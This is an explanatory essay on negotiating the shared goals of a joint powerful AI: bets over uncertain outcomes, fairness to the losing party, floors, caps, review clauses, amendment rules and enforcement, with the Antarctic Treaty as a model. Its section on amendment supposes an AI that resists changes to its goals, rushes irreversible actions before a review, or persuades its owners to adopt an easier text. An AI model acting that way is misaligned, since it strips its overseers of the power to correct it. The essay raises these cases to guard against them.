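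If all four answers are yes, the party has had bad luck under a sound deal, and the arbitrator should normally uphold it. Ben is in this position. He knew the odds were even, the balance of power hasn't changed, he still loves libraries, and he knew from the plan that he might get none.

### Why Ben's bad luck doesn't release him

The deal benefited Ben when he made it, since it gave him an average of 150 libraries and an equal split would have given him 100. That gain depended on the deal being binding. If the loser can always withdraw and take an equal split, Ben will withdraw when gardens are cheap and Ada will withdraw when libraries are. Each then averages 100, as if they had never made the deal. The right Ben is asking for would therefore have left him with 50 fewer libraries on average if both parties had held it from the start.

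Some legal theorists would uphold the deal simply because Ben chose it. *Rawls and Contract Law* (2005) describes their view that a contract is fair because it embodies what the parties willed, unless the procedure was flawed.

Even people who want society to compensate for bad luck may hesitate here. *Egalitarianism, option luck* discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between *option luck*, which comes from a risk that someone should have anticipated and could have declined, and *brute luck*, which comes from any other risk. Ben's loss was option luck because he could have insisted on an equal split. If his only alternative had been a race he was almost sure to lose, his loss would look more like brute luck. Dworkin accepted that the difference may be a matter of degree.

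### Would Ben keep the deal if nobody could make him?

Ben could also reason *updatelessly*, as in Dai's puzzle, and follow the policy he would have chosen before learning the facts. The standard illustration is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone who predicts people's behaviour very reliably tosses a fair coin. On heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predicted you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and they ask for the $100. Paying now gets you nothing, but an updateless reasoner pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

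Whether this reasoning tells Ben to keep his deal depends on how well Ada can predict him. If both keep it, he averages 150 libraries. If he secretly plans to withdraw whenever he loses, and Ada always keeps her side, he gets 300 libraries when he wins and 50 when he loses, an average of 175. But if Ada sees through him before signing, she will insist on an equal split, and he will average 100. When the chance that she sees through him is $q$, his average from planning to withdraw is

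$$175(1-q) + 100q = 175 - 75q.$$

This is less than 150 if $q$ is above one third. An updateless Ben would then keep the deal even if no court could force him to. If Ada is easier to fool, he needs another reason to keep it, such as having promised.

New information is usually a good reason to change course, and the plan already responds to it, since the AI builds gardens because it has learned that they are cheap. Ben wants to change the weights as well, but the deal was worth signing because the weights were fixed.

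It also matters how far back the reasoning starts. Ben could ask which policy he would have chosen before he knew that he cared about libraries. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objects to a similar way of thinking, because a person who imagines having an equal chance of being anybody, with anybody's aims, has no aims of their own by which to judge the gamble. The date of signing is a more natural starting point for an arbitrator, because Ada and Ben then knew what they wanted but not who would win.

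### Fair chances and fair results

The economist Diamond (1967) raised the objection to Harsanyi about the coin toss between a garden and a library in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. People who share his concern for fairness disagree about what to equalise. *Ex ante egalitarians* want people to have equal prospects, so they can approve of Ada and Ben's plan, which gives each an average of 150. *Ex post egalitarians* want equal results, which the plan can't provide because one party will end up with 300 and the other with nothing. According to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014), anyone who wants more equality than Harsanyi's theorem allows must choose between irrationality and paternalism.

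Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, uses climate change to illustrate the irrationality. Suppose climate change will either benefit hot regions and harm cold ones, or do the reverse, and both outcomes are much worse than no climate change. If everyone's average prospects stay the same, an ex ante egalitarian has to call climate change harmless while knowing that it will end in catastrophe.

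The paternalism appears when an ex post egalitarian adds up, say, the square roots of people's utilities to favour the worse off. Suppose Ada and Ben can each have a utility of 100 for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances that both get 196 or both get 16. Both prefer the gamble because it averages 106, and it can't create any inequality between them. The egalitarian still chooses the certain 100, because its square root is 10, while the square roots of the gamble's outcomes, 14 and 4, average only 9.

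Fleurbaey's solution is to replace each unequal result with the equal result that would be just as good, and then take the average over the possible futures. With square roots, the equal result for utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$ is

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{u_A}+\sqrt{u_B}}{2}\right)^2.$$

Under this approach, the gamble is acceptable because the shares are already equal in either outcome, at 196 each or 16 each. The table shows the result of applying it to Ada and Ben's plans, assuming a garden and a library are equally valuable.

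| Units for the cheap good | Average for each party | Equal result that would be just as good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 75 |
| 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 93 |

Someone this concerned about equality would reject both the plan that left Ben with nothing and the equal split. They would prefer that the AI put 75 units into the cheap good, a plan that would have given Ben 25 libraries.

Fleurbaey admits that the method has an awkward consequence. Suppose Ann swaps a guaranteed 2 for an even chance of 4 or 0, while Bob has 2 either way. Ann doesn't mind and nothing changes for Bob, yet the method can count against the swap because it leaves the two of them unequal. Applying the method to everyone who has ever lived could make the right decision today depend on how well off dead people were.

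### Deciding as if the loser were known

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) gives a more direct argument against plans like Ben's. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). Another would leave one child with perfect sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65). Each child is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the second medicine gives both a higher expected utility, 0.825.

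Teresa cares enough about the worse off that she would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would be unlucky, whether Bill or Adam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, because she already knows what she would decide with full information. By the same reasoning, an arbitrator who would favour an equal split whichever good turned out to be cheap should favour it before finding out.

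Ada and Ben can reply that they are adults who agreed to the risk. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that such consent would change what Teresa should do. Respecting someone's uninformed wishes may not promote their autonomy, and autonomy covers only choices that a person has a right to make. The medicine belongs to Teresa, so the choice is hers. But Ada and Ben own the resources they gambled with, so this second point supports their reply. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that an agent whose job is to promote each person's expected interests may have good reason to do what both prefer.

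Public officials are a harder case. In 2009, an American task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Screening would still have helped some of those who would otherwise end up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials must consider how health is distributed as well as each woman's prospects. A government that gambles with its citizens' share of an AI seems to have a similar duty.

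Ben's lost chance gives him no libraries, but it may still matter. If equal chances are fair in themselves, his loss is less unfair than if Ada had taken everything, because he had an equal chance. How much less unfair is a matter of judgement, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open.

### Promises that people can't keep

Rawls has a different objection to agreements that can go very badly for someone, which he calls the *strains of commitment*. In his view, people sign an agreement in good faith only if they could honour it even if the worst happened. The problem is especially serious when the agreement is permanent.

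Waldron (2015) explains in *The Strains of Commitment* that this argument doesn't depend on maximin or on an unusual fear of risk. Someone who enjoys gambling should still refuse a bet if they couldn't bear to pay up. Ben can probably live without new libraries. A country that might lose the means to feed its people is in a much worse position, and its promise to accept that result wouldn't be credible.

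This is mainly a reason not to sign such a deal, and less clearly a reason to release a party who has already signed, especially one who misled the other by signing with no intention of accepting a loss. An AI could enforce terms that the loser wants to escape, but people who face ruin may try to sabotage the AI, so enforcement doesn't remove the strain of keeping the agreement.

Defenders of the agreement might say that gains and losses will even out over many decisions, as the economist Francis Edgeworth argued in defense of utilitarian policies. Rawls replies that Edgeworth's argument needs many small decisions with roughly independent effects, and that some decisions are large and lasting. If a country abolishes its tariffs on imported food, for example, landowners may be permanently worse off relative to industry. Setting the goals of a powerful AI looks much more like one of these large,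 lasting decisions than like a series of small ones.

Ben may also have a daughter who loves libraries and never signed anything. Rawls thinks we are more reluctant to take great risks for our descendants than for ourselves, and that we take them only if they are unavoidable or if the likely gains are so large that our descendants would think it irresponsible to have refused, even if the gamble went badly. Ben could tell his daughter that refusing the gamble would also have been a choice on her behalf, and a worse one on average, but he couldn't tell her that she agreed to it. The longer the deal lasts, the more of the people living under it will never have agreed to it.

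### When the decision itself was bad

Forethought gives Russian privatisation as an example of decisions that people had reason to regret. In the 1990s, the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. As a result, wealth became extremely concentrated among a few insiders.

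Someone who sold shares at a fair price just before the company struck oil had bad luck. Someone who sold them for almost nothing, without knowing what a share was, made a bad decision, even if the company later collapsed. Someone who knew what the shares were worth but needed money for food that week may have reasoned well, and the complaint is then about the pressure they were under.

To tell these cases apart, the arbitrator could give the party's original information to a competent adviser who doesn't know what happened next. If the adviser would have signed, the party probably only regrets the result. Courts don't normally cancel a contract for poor judgement alone. Forethought thinks that deals over future resources could justify broader grounds for cancellation, but it is unsure who should judge or how they would separate real mistakes from ordinary regret.

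Spurious unanimity also weakens the case for a deal, even if neither party reasoned badly. Mongin (2017) holds that it has no normative standing, so the arbitrator has less reason to uphold the plan if Ada and Ben each signed because they were confident that their own preferred good would take few resources to produce.

The parties could avoid all these mistakes by refusing to make early deals, but they would lose the insurance and power-sharing that are possible only while the future is uncertain. This loss is easy to overlook because arbitrators only hear complaints about deals that were made. Forethought is confident that allowing some deals, with safeguards, would be much better than allowing none.

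### When power has shifted

Suppose the United States and China sign the even split in Forethought's example, and a year later one of them has a 99% chance of winning. That country would now want more than 90% of the resources to give up the race, so the even split looks like a terrible deal for it. But the split was meant to protect each country in case it fell behind, and the leader is asking to withdraw because it turned out not to need that protection. If the arbitrator allows this, no weaker party can rely on such a deal again.

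Agreements that expire create a similar problem. Forethought warns that whoever is stronger at renegotiation will get better terms, which destroys much of what the parties gained by agreeing early. They may also race to strengthen their positions as the expiry date approaches, and the original deal may then collapse.

The weaker party may have a better complaint if the stronger one has started to decide for itself what the terms mean. The remedy is to enforce the original meaning. But a country that can take almost everything has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation, so an arbitrator may rule correctly and be unable to enforce the ruling.

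### When a party's values have changed

Now suppose that the AI divides its resources equally and Ben, after years of study, stops caring about libraries and wants observatories. The AI could serve the values Ben had when he signed or the values he has now. If he owns 50 units outright, he can switch them to observatories without reducing Ada's share.

This is harder if the AI maximises a weighted sum, because someone must decide how much an observatory counts. Suppose one library counts as three gardens, an observatory takes ten units, and Ben claims that an observatory is worth 100 libraries to him. A unit then produces the equivalent of 30 gardens if the AI uses it for observatories, but only 3 if it makes gardens, so Ben gets everything. Parties would have a reason to acquire extravagant tastes, or to pretend to. A party whose values change should therefore be able to redirect its share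 but not enlarge it.

The arbitrator should also ask what caused the change. If Ben was moved by facts and arguments his earlier self would have respected, he has probably learned something. The arbitrator should be more suspicious if the change followed heavy persuasion by an AI or began the day after he lost.

Some parties may have made agreements that depend on the results of reflection. In one of Forethought's examples, Adam agrees to pay Annie if AI concludes after extensive reflection that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, is roughly correct. Annie pays him if it concludes the opposite. Whoever loses this bet has had bad luck, even if the same reflection also changes their values.

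The parties could instead ask the AI from the start to serve their *idealised values*, meaning what they would want if they were better informed. Yudkowsky's proposal would use such values for all of humanity. Suppose Ben wants libraries only because he mistakenly believes they help children learn to read. An AI that combines the parties' present wants will build the libraries anyway, while one that combines their idealised values might build schools.

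Whether Ben should accept this depends on why he wants libraries. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that reflection would lead him to prefer gardens. If he cares about libraries for their own sake and the AI follows his idealised values, his 50 units will produce an expected 40 libraries instead of 50. He would need 62.5 units to make up the loss. If he wants libraries only because he thinks they are worth wanting, he loses nothing, since he would want the AI to correct his mistake.

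Ada and Ben would also have to agree on how the idealisation works, including what information to use and when to stop. Either might try to choose a process that favours their own side. Forethought notes that leaders may not fully trust or understand the AI advice that shapes their decisions, so they may reasonably refuse to be bound by values they don't yet recognise as theirs.

People sometimes realize later that their agreement seriously harms others. If Ada and Ben come to believe that their AI has been mistreating conscious digital workers, the workers have the strongest claim, since they never agreed to the arrangement. Ada can't insist on her gardens at their expense just because Ben once agreed.

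### Results that nobody described

Rawls requires people to be able to honour an agreement in all relevant and *foreseeable* circumstances. An outcome that nobody could have foreseen differs from an unlikely one that the parties discussed and accepted.

Suppose the AI invents a simulated garden and can make a thousand of them from one unit. Ada and Ben's plan counts one garden the same as one library, so an AI that followed it literally would build 100,000 simulated gardens. If Ada thinks these are worthless, both she and Ben are worse off, and they should be glad to agree to exclude them.

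The dispute is harder if Ada values each simulated garden at a hundredth of a real one. All 100 units would then be worth 1,000 real gardens to her. If the parties had used the zero-one rule and recalculated it now, each real garden would count only 30% as much as before, because her best outcome would have risen from 300 real gardens to the equivalent of 1,000. The arbitrator should therefore keep the original scale and work out only where simulated gardens belong on it, preferably using evidence of Ada's tastes from before the invention.

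But on that scale, simulated gardens beat libraries even when libraries are cheap, so Ben gets nothing either way. The arbitrator has to ask what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought of such inventions before signing. If the AI could just as easily have invented a simulated library, they might well have accepted the risk as another fair gamble. If such inventions could only have favored gardens, Ben would have demanded something in return, and he has a good case for getting it now.

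## Drafting terms that can survive new information

Ada and Ben can make an arbitrator's job easier by writing terms for bad luck, mistakes and new inventions before they sign, but most such terms lower what each can expect from the deal. We can calculate the loss in the earlier example, where either good is equally likely to be the easier one to make, and a unit makes 3 of the easier good or 1 of the other. With equal weights, all 100 units go to the easier good, and each party averages 150.

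Suppose a clause makes the AI use one of those units for the good that takes more resources to produce. The lucky party loses 3 of what it wants, and the unlucky party gains 1. Ada and Ben are equally likely to be either, so each loses 1 on average. The table applies this average loss per unit to several sets of terms.

| Terms | Average for each party | What the unlucky party gets |
|---|---|---|
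| Equal weights only | 150 | 0 |
| Equal weights, with a floor of 20 units each | 130 | 20 |
| Equal weights, but the loser can demand an equal split and succeeds half the time | 125 | 50 or 0 |
| Equal weights for 40 units, with talks about the other 60 after the facts are known | 120 | 30 |
| Each party owns half and may stake 10% of it | 105 | 45 |
| An equal split, or equal weights that the loser can always reopen | 100 | 50 |

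### Weights, shares and contingent terms

Fixed weights give the highest average and prevent later haggling, but they don't protect the losing party. They also work only if the text fixes the scale on which the AI measures each party's utility. Fixed shares of resources need no common scale, and each party can easily check that it has received its share. However, an equal split gives each party 50 less on average than fixed weights do.

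A *contingent term* changes the division if something specified happens. For example, Ada and Ben could agree that every unit goes to gardens if a test shows that gardens are cheap, and to libraries otherwise. This is the all-or-nothing plan without any weights, but it depends on the test. If the test picks the wrong good with probability $e$, each party's average is

$$150(1-e) + 50e = 150 - 100e.$$

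A test that is wrong 20% of the time therefore costs each party 20, as much as a floor of 20 units.

Rigged tests are probably a bigger worry than honest errors. If a unit makes 1 library and either 0.99 or 1.01 gardens, a tiny adjustment to the test moves all 100 units. A sliding scale would make cheating less rewarding. For example, the gardens' share of the units could be the number of gardens a unit can make, divided by the total of that number and the number of libraries it can make. The same adjustment would then move only about half a unit. In the original example, this scale gives 75 units to the good that is easier to make and 25 to the other, so each party averages 125 instead of the 150 it would average if all the units went to the easier good. That is a lot to give up for protection against a rigged test, and the parties may do better to hire a tester they both trust.

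Contingent terms can also contain implicit bets if the parties expect different results, so each term should pass the no-betting test.

### Floors and caps

A *floor* is a minimum share that a party gets whatever happens. With a floor of $f$ units each, a party gets $3(100-f)$ of what it wants if it is lucky and $f$ if it is unlucky. The average is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3(100-f) + \tfrac12 f = 150 - f.$$

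A floor of 20 leaves each party with an average of 130, and the unlucky one gets 20 gardens or libraries instead of none.

The calculation of this loss assumes constant returns. With square-root utilities and equal weights, the AI already uses 25 units for the expensive good, so a floor of 20 causes no loss. The floor can still be worth writing down in case somebody has misjudged the utilities.

The parties also have to decide how to measure the floor. If Ben's floor is 20 libraries and a library turns out to take 5 units, his floor uses all 100 units and Ada gets nothing. If his floor is 20 units, Ada's loss is limited, but he gets only four libraries. A fixed number of units also works badly when the AI's total capability is unknown, because 20 units is more than a weak AI controls but a tiny fraction of what a very strong AI controls. A percentage avoids this problem, though ten parties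 with a floor of 10% each would have nothing left to trade. However the parties measure the floor, the AI should set it aside before taking any gambles.

A cap on stakes protects people in a similar way. Forethought suggests society could forbid anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. If Ada and Ben each own 50 units, each could stake only 5. The unlucky party would keep 45 units, and each would get 105 units on average.

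A cap limits the damage from a foolish deal without requiring anyone to decide which deals are foolish. But a 10% cap also gives up nine tenths of the gain. Forethought suggests having a cap "at least early on", but raising it later may not help much, because the parties can make these deals only while they remain uncertain. The cap should also apply to the total of a person's deals, because otherwise someone could stake 10% with each of ten partners and lose everything.

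### Ways out for the loser

Ben may want a right to renegotiate if he loses. If the loser can demand an equal split and gets it with probability $r$, each party averages $150 - 50r$. A demand that always succeeds eliminates the gain from the deal, and with one that succeeds half the time, each party averages 125.

A guaranteed floor of 25 units gives the unlucky party as much on average as a claim to 50 units that succeeds half the time, but without the risk of getting nothing. Anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the floor, even before counting legal fees.

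A voiding clause is narrower, because it should cancel only deals that were bad decisions when they were made. Forethought suggests that parties could name a future AI model and agree to void their deal if that model finds it was poorly conceived. It also notes that people who make reckless deals may not choose such a clause, so the law might have to require one for some deals.

Suppose the judge can't always distinguish a bad decision from bad luck, and lets the loser out of one sound deal in ten. This lowers each party's average outcome by about 5, but the clause could still be worth having. Say an equal split would have given Ben 100 on average, and there is a 5% chance that he has made a blunder that would leave him with nothing. A judge who always catches the blunder raises his average outcome by about 5.

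How much the parties lose by allowing withdrawal also depends on when they allow it. If Ben can withdraw only before anyone knows which good takes fewer units to produce, he can correct a mistake but not escape bad luck, so in this example the parties lose almost nothing by allowing it. A right to void the deal after the AI has built 300 gardens may be worthless because there are no units left to return. The drafters could make the AI hold back some resources until the deadline for complaints has passed.

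### Review dates and the Antarctic Treaty

Parties who can't foresee how they will use resources in the distant future could divide only some resources now. In Forethought's example, a first deal would cover resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and the parties would commit to negotiating about the rest near the end of that period.

If Ada and Ben apply equal weights to 40 units and wait to divide the other 60 until they know which good is cheap, they will probably split those 60 equally. Each then averages 60 from the first 40 units and 60 from the rest, or 120 in total. If they also waste 10 units competing for a better position before the talks, the average falls to 110.

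Forethought mentions the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible.

Under Article XII of *The Antarctic Treaty*, the *consultative parties*, the countries with full voting rights, can amend the treaty at any time if they all agree. Once it has been in force for 30 years, any one of them can request a review conference, but the treaty doesn't expire then. A majority at the conference can approve an amendment, but it takes effect only if every consultative party ratifies it. If they don't all ratify it within two years, any country can give notice that it is leaving, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later.

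So a dissatisfied country can use the review to make its case, but a majority cannot use it to rewrite the treaty. If others block a change that a majority supports, the dissatisfied country can leave after a delay. According to the British Antarctic Territory's *Antarctic Treaty*, the treaty came into force on 23 June 1961, so countries could request a review from June 1991. It remains in force indefinitely, and its membership had grown from 12 countries to 54 by May 2019.

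Several countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and under Article IV of the treaty, nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. A country therefore can't improve its legal position by racing to build more bases before a review. Ada and Ben could similarly agree that any later talks will measure gains from the no-deal outcome as it stood when they signed. Ben would then gain nothing under the agreement by preparing to salt the land before the review, though he might still gain in practice if he becomes strong enough to ignore the agreement.

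The drafters also need to decide what happens if a review fails. The *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) bans mining until a binding set of rules for deciding whether to allow it is in force. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains that the ban does not expire in 2048, contrary to a common belief. That is only the year when a country can first request a review of the protocol, 50 years after it came into force. If the ban lapsed whenever talks failed, a country that wanted to mine could end it by stalling.

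### Who can change the text

If every party must agree to an amendment, a mistake that benefits one of them is much harder to correct than one that hurts them all. Suppose a drafting error counts each library as a tenth of a garden. The AI then builds only gardens, even when libraries are cheaper. This benefits Ada, so she has good reason to refuse a correction. Ben could offer her something in return, but the error may have left him with nothing to offer.

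Majority rule is dangerous for minorities. Suppose Ada's sister joins the project, and the agreement still gives gardens and libraries equal weight. The sisters can outvote Ben and remove libraries from the AI's goals. The average number of libraries then falls from 150 to zero, while the average number of gardens rises from 150 to only 200. With two parties, a majority vote requires unanimity, so Ada and Ben would need a third person to break ties.

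A veto can also produce good results. In 1988, governments finished negotiating an agreement that would have allowed regulated mining in Antarctica. Australia, joined by France, was central to the decision not to bring it into force, and pushed instead for the protocol that bans mining. But governments that wanted to mine could use the same power to block an environmental rule.

The *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* makes its main text harder to amend than its arbitration procedure. For the first 50 years, amending the main text requires unanimity among the consultative parties. After that, a review conference can adopt an amendment by a majority that includes three quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991. The amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the current consultative parties, including all of those from 1991, have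 ratified it. A change to the arbitration procedure adopted at a consultative meeting normally takes effect a year later unless a consultative party objects or asks for more time.

Ada and Ben could divide their text in a similar way, using a quick procedure to change matters such as reporting dates but requiring unanimity to change weights and floors. They should also require unanimity to change the scale, because otherwise someone could take away Ben's influence without changing his weight, by changing how the AI counts libraries.

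An amendment rule is useless if the AI is so committed to the original formula that it resists any change. Such an AI might also rush to build gardens before a review that could give them less weight. The parties could instead give it the goal of following whichever text is currently valid, but nobody has shown how to guarantee this in an AI more capable than its owners. An AI with that goal might also try to persuade the parties to adopt a text that is easy to satisfy. They would be wise to test several amendments while the AI controls very little, and to limit the irreversible actions it can take before each review.

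### Who decides what the text leaves out

The text will leave some cases out. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a *complete contract* as one that would match an AI's behaviour to its owners' aims in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because there are too many situations to list. Ordinary contracts are incomplete too, but courts and customs supply many of the missing terms. A caterer who promises lunch for fifty knows without a clause that the food must be safe to eat. An AI may not fill gaps the way people would, and great powers have no common court that can fill them.

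The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied who should decide the cases that a contract doesn't cover. They call this authority *residual control rights*. In their theory, who holds it matters even before such a case arises. If Ben supplies the computers and Ada decides every unclear case, he may supply fewer, because she can use the gaps in their agreement to take what the computers produce. In practice, according to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), who gets this authority usually depends on the parties' bargaining power, information and expertise, and on who bears the risks.

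Suppose there is a 10% chance that something happens which the text doesn't cover, and that whoever decides can then take all 100 units. A party that always gets every unit averages 200. If Ada has the right to decide, she averages

$$0.9 \times 150 + 0.1 \times 200 = 155,$$

and Ben averages 135. The right is worth 5 to her and costs him 15, so she couldn't offer him enough to make it worth selling. A neutral arbitrator who follows the spirit of the deal would keep both at 150. If they toss a coin to choose the decider each time, both average 145.

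*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* proposes leaving urgent, local and routine decisions to the AI, while people keep long-term strategy, new questions of value, and decisions with serious or irreversible safety risks. The AI could then choose which hedge to plant, but people would decide whether a simulated garden counts as a garden. Ada and Ben would still have to agree on who makes the decisions left to people.

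The two Antarctic agreements handle disputes differently. Under the original treaty, a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it consents, so a country that expects to lose can refuse. Under the protocol, any party to a dispute about mining or several other subjects can refer it for settlement if talks don't produce an agreed method within 12 months. By default, the dispute goes to three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and they jointly choose a third from neither country. If they can't agree on the third, the president of the International Court of Justice appoints one.

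The protocol's approach seems much better for a joint AI, because neither party can keep a gap open by refusing to discuss it. But an AI could use all 100 units in far less than 12 months, so the text should require it to either pause the disputed use until the arbitrators decide or set aside enough resources until then to compensate the winner.

### One merged AI or two separate ones

Ada and Ben could avoid many of these clauses by building two AIs and splitting the resources equally between them. The main argument for one AI with merged goals is that it can plan for both parties at once. In the earlier example, two AIs that each had half the fertile soil and half the building stone would produce 150 gardens and 50 libraries in total, while a joint plan would produce 250 gardens and 75 libraries.

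But the owners of separate AIs can trade. If Ada swaps her stone for Ben's soil, they get the same 250 gardens and 75 libraries. In theory, if bargaining takes no time or resources and everyone keeps their promises, separate owners can trade to reach any result that a joint AI would choose. So merging is most useful where trade is slow or hard to enforce, or where one project has to serve both parties, such as a library with a garden on its roof.

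The bet on efficiency is hard to enforce between separate owners. A merged AI builds whatever is most efficient to build, but with separate AIs, the loser has to hand over 50 units after learning that it has lost. If the loser refuses with probability $r$, each party's average is again $150 - 50r$.

Separate AIs make it easier to leave. Ben can take his 50 units and use them for observatories without asking Ada. If he leaves a merged project, someone has to divide what the AI controls, and he may not have an AI of his own to run his share. But easy exit has as large a downside as a right to reopen the deal, because a loser who can always leave with half the resources can undo the bet.

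A division of land or computing power is also easier to check than an AI's goals. But Tomasik points out that merging goals can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose several groups are about to send probes to other stars. If they divided space into regions, each group would have a reason to take more than its share, but not if every probe carried the same "compromise payload", because extra territory would then help everyone equally.

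The parties would still have to check the common payload before launch, and checking it may not be enough. Tomasik doubts that AIs which keep learning and changing can reliably preserve their goals over billions of years, and he notes that inspectors aren't much use if the people they inspect can destroy them. He thinks it might work better for every region to contain a balance of groups that can restrain each other.

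Ada and Ben could each keep 20 units under a separate AI and put the remaining 60 into a merged one. The merged AI would produce an average of 90 for each party, and their own units would produce another 40. The total is 130, the same as with a floor of 20 units, but Ben would already control his floor and wouldn't have to trust a merged AI to provide it.

### When one side becomes stronger

None of these terms will help Ben if Ada becomes strong enough to ignore them. One of Forethought's suggestions is to keep either side from reaching that point. Both could grow in proportion, watch each other closely, and retaliate against small violations.

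Suppose Ada and Ben have separate AIs that receive 10 units at a time, 5 each. Each batch is equally likely to suit gardens or libraries, and the loser is supposed to give the winner its 5 units. A loser that refuses gets 5 gardens or libraries from those units, but the arrangement ends and its average from each later batch falls from 15 to 10. Handing over the units is therefore worthwhile if the loser expects at least one more batch on average, which is true if each batch has at least a 50% chance of leading to another.

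This can fail if the parties know which batch is the last. The loser of that batch has no reason to honor the deal, so in the batch before it the parties have no future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning can undo the deal all the way back to the first batch. Agreements with a fixed expiry date carry this risk. The arrangement also fails if the parties learn from the first batch that libraries will always be expensive, since Ben would then expect to lose every batch.

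According to Forethought, this kind of cooperation can last only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections to check compliance with their nuclear arms treaties. They also limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable, which made breaking the deal less attractive. Inspection may be harder for AI, because a country might secretly develop the technology it needs to break away.

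The Antarctic Treaty allows thorough inspection. Each consultative party can send observers to any station at any time, and countries must announce their expeditions in advance. But no country could have dominated all the others by seizing Antarctica, so the treaty's survival is weak evidence that a similar deal would hold when one side could dominate the rest.

Countries could also use AI to bind themselves to a deal. Each might give an AI system the authority to retaliate against violations, or to damage its own country's assets if that country broke the deal. The other side would then have to verify what this system would do, which could be as hard as verifying the original promise. Two countries could also jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to stop either from cheating. In the past, everyone would have wanted to capture such a force, but Forethought thinks a jointly designed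 AI might in principle be tamper-proof. Forethought is unsure whether these methods would work, but is more hopeful than not.

Some of the earlier drafting choices would matter more with a joint enforcer, because it would enforce a mistaken scale as firmly as a correct one. The parties should therefore settle the rules for gaps and amendments before they give it any power.

### A checklist for reviewing a draft

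- Calculate what each party gets in every case you can foresee. If a party couldn't live with its worst result, add a floor or change the division.
- Make sure the text fixes the scale as well as the weights, and that nobody can recalculate either without permission.
- Add up all the floors and check that even the weakest AI could provide them.
- For each contingent term, find out who runs the test and how much a party could gain by rigging it.
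- Estimate how often a loser could use each exit, review or voiding clause to get an equal split, and subtract the cost from the expected gain.
- Find out what happens if a review fails, and who would benefit from making it fail.
- Name the person or body that decides cases the text doesn't cover, and tell the AI what to do while it waits.
- Try the amendment rule on an error that benefits one party, and then on a majority that wants to take a minority's share.
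- Suppose one party could take everything tomorrow, and write down what would stop it.
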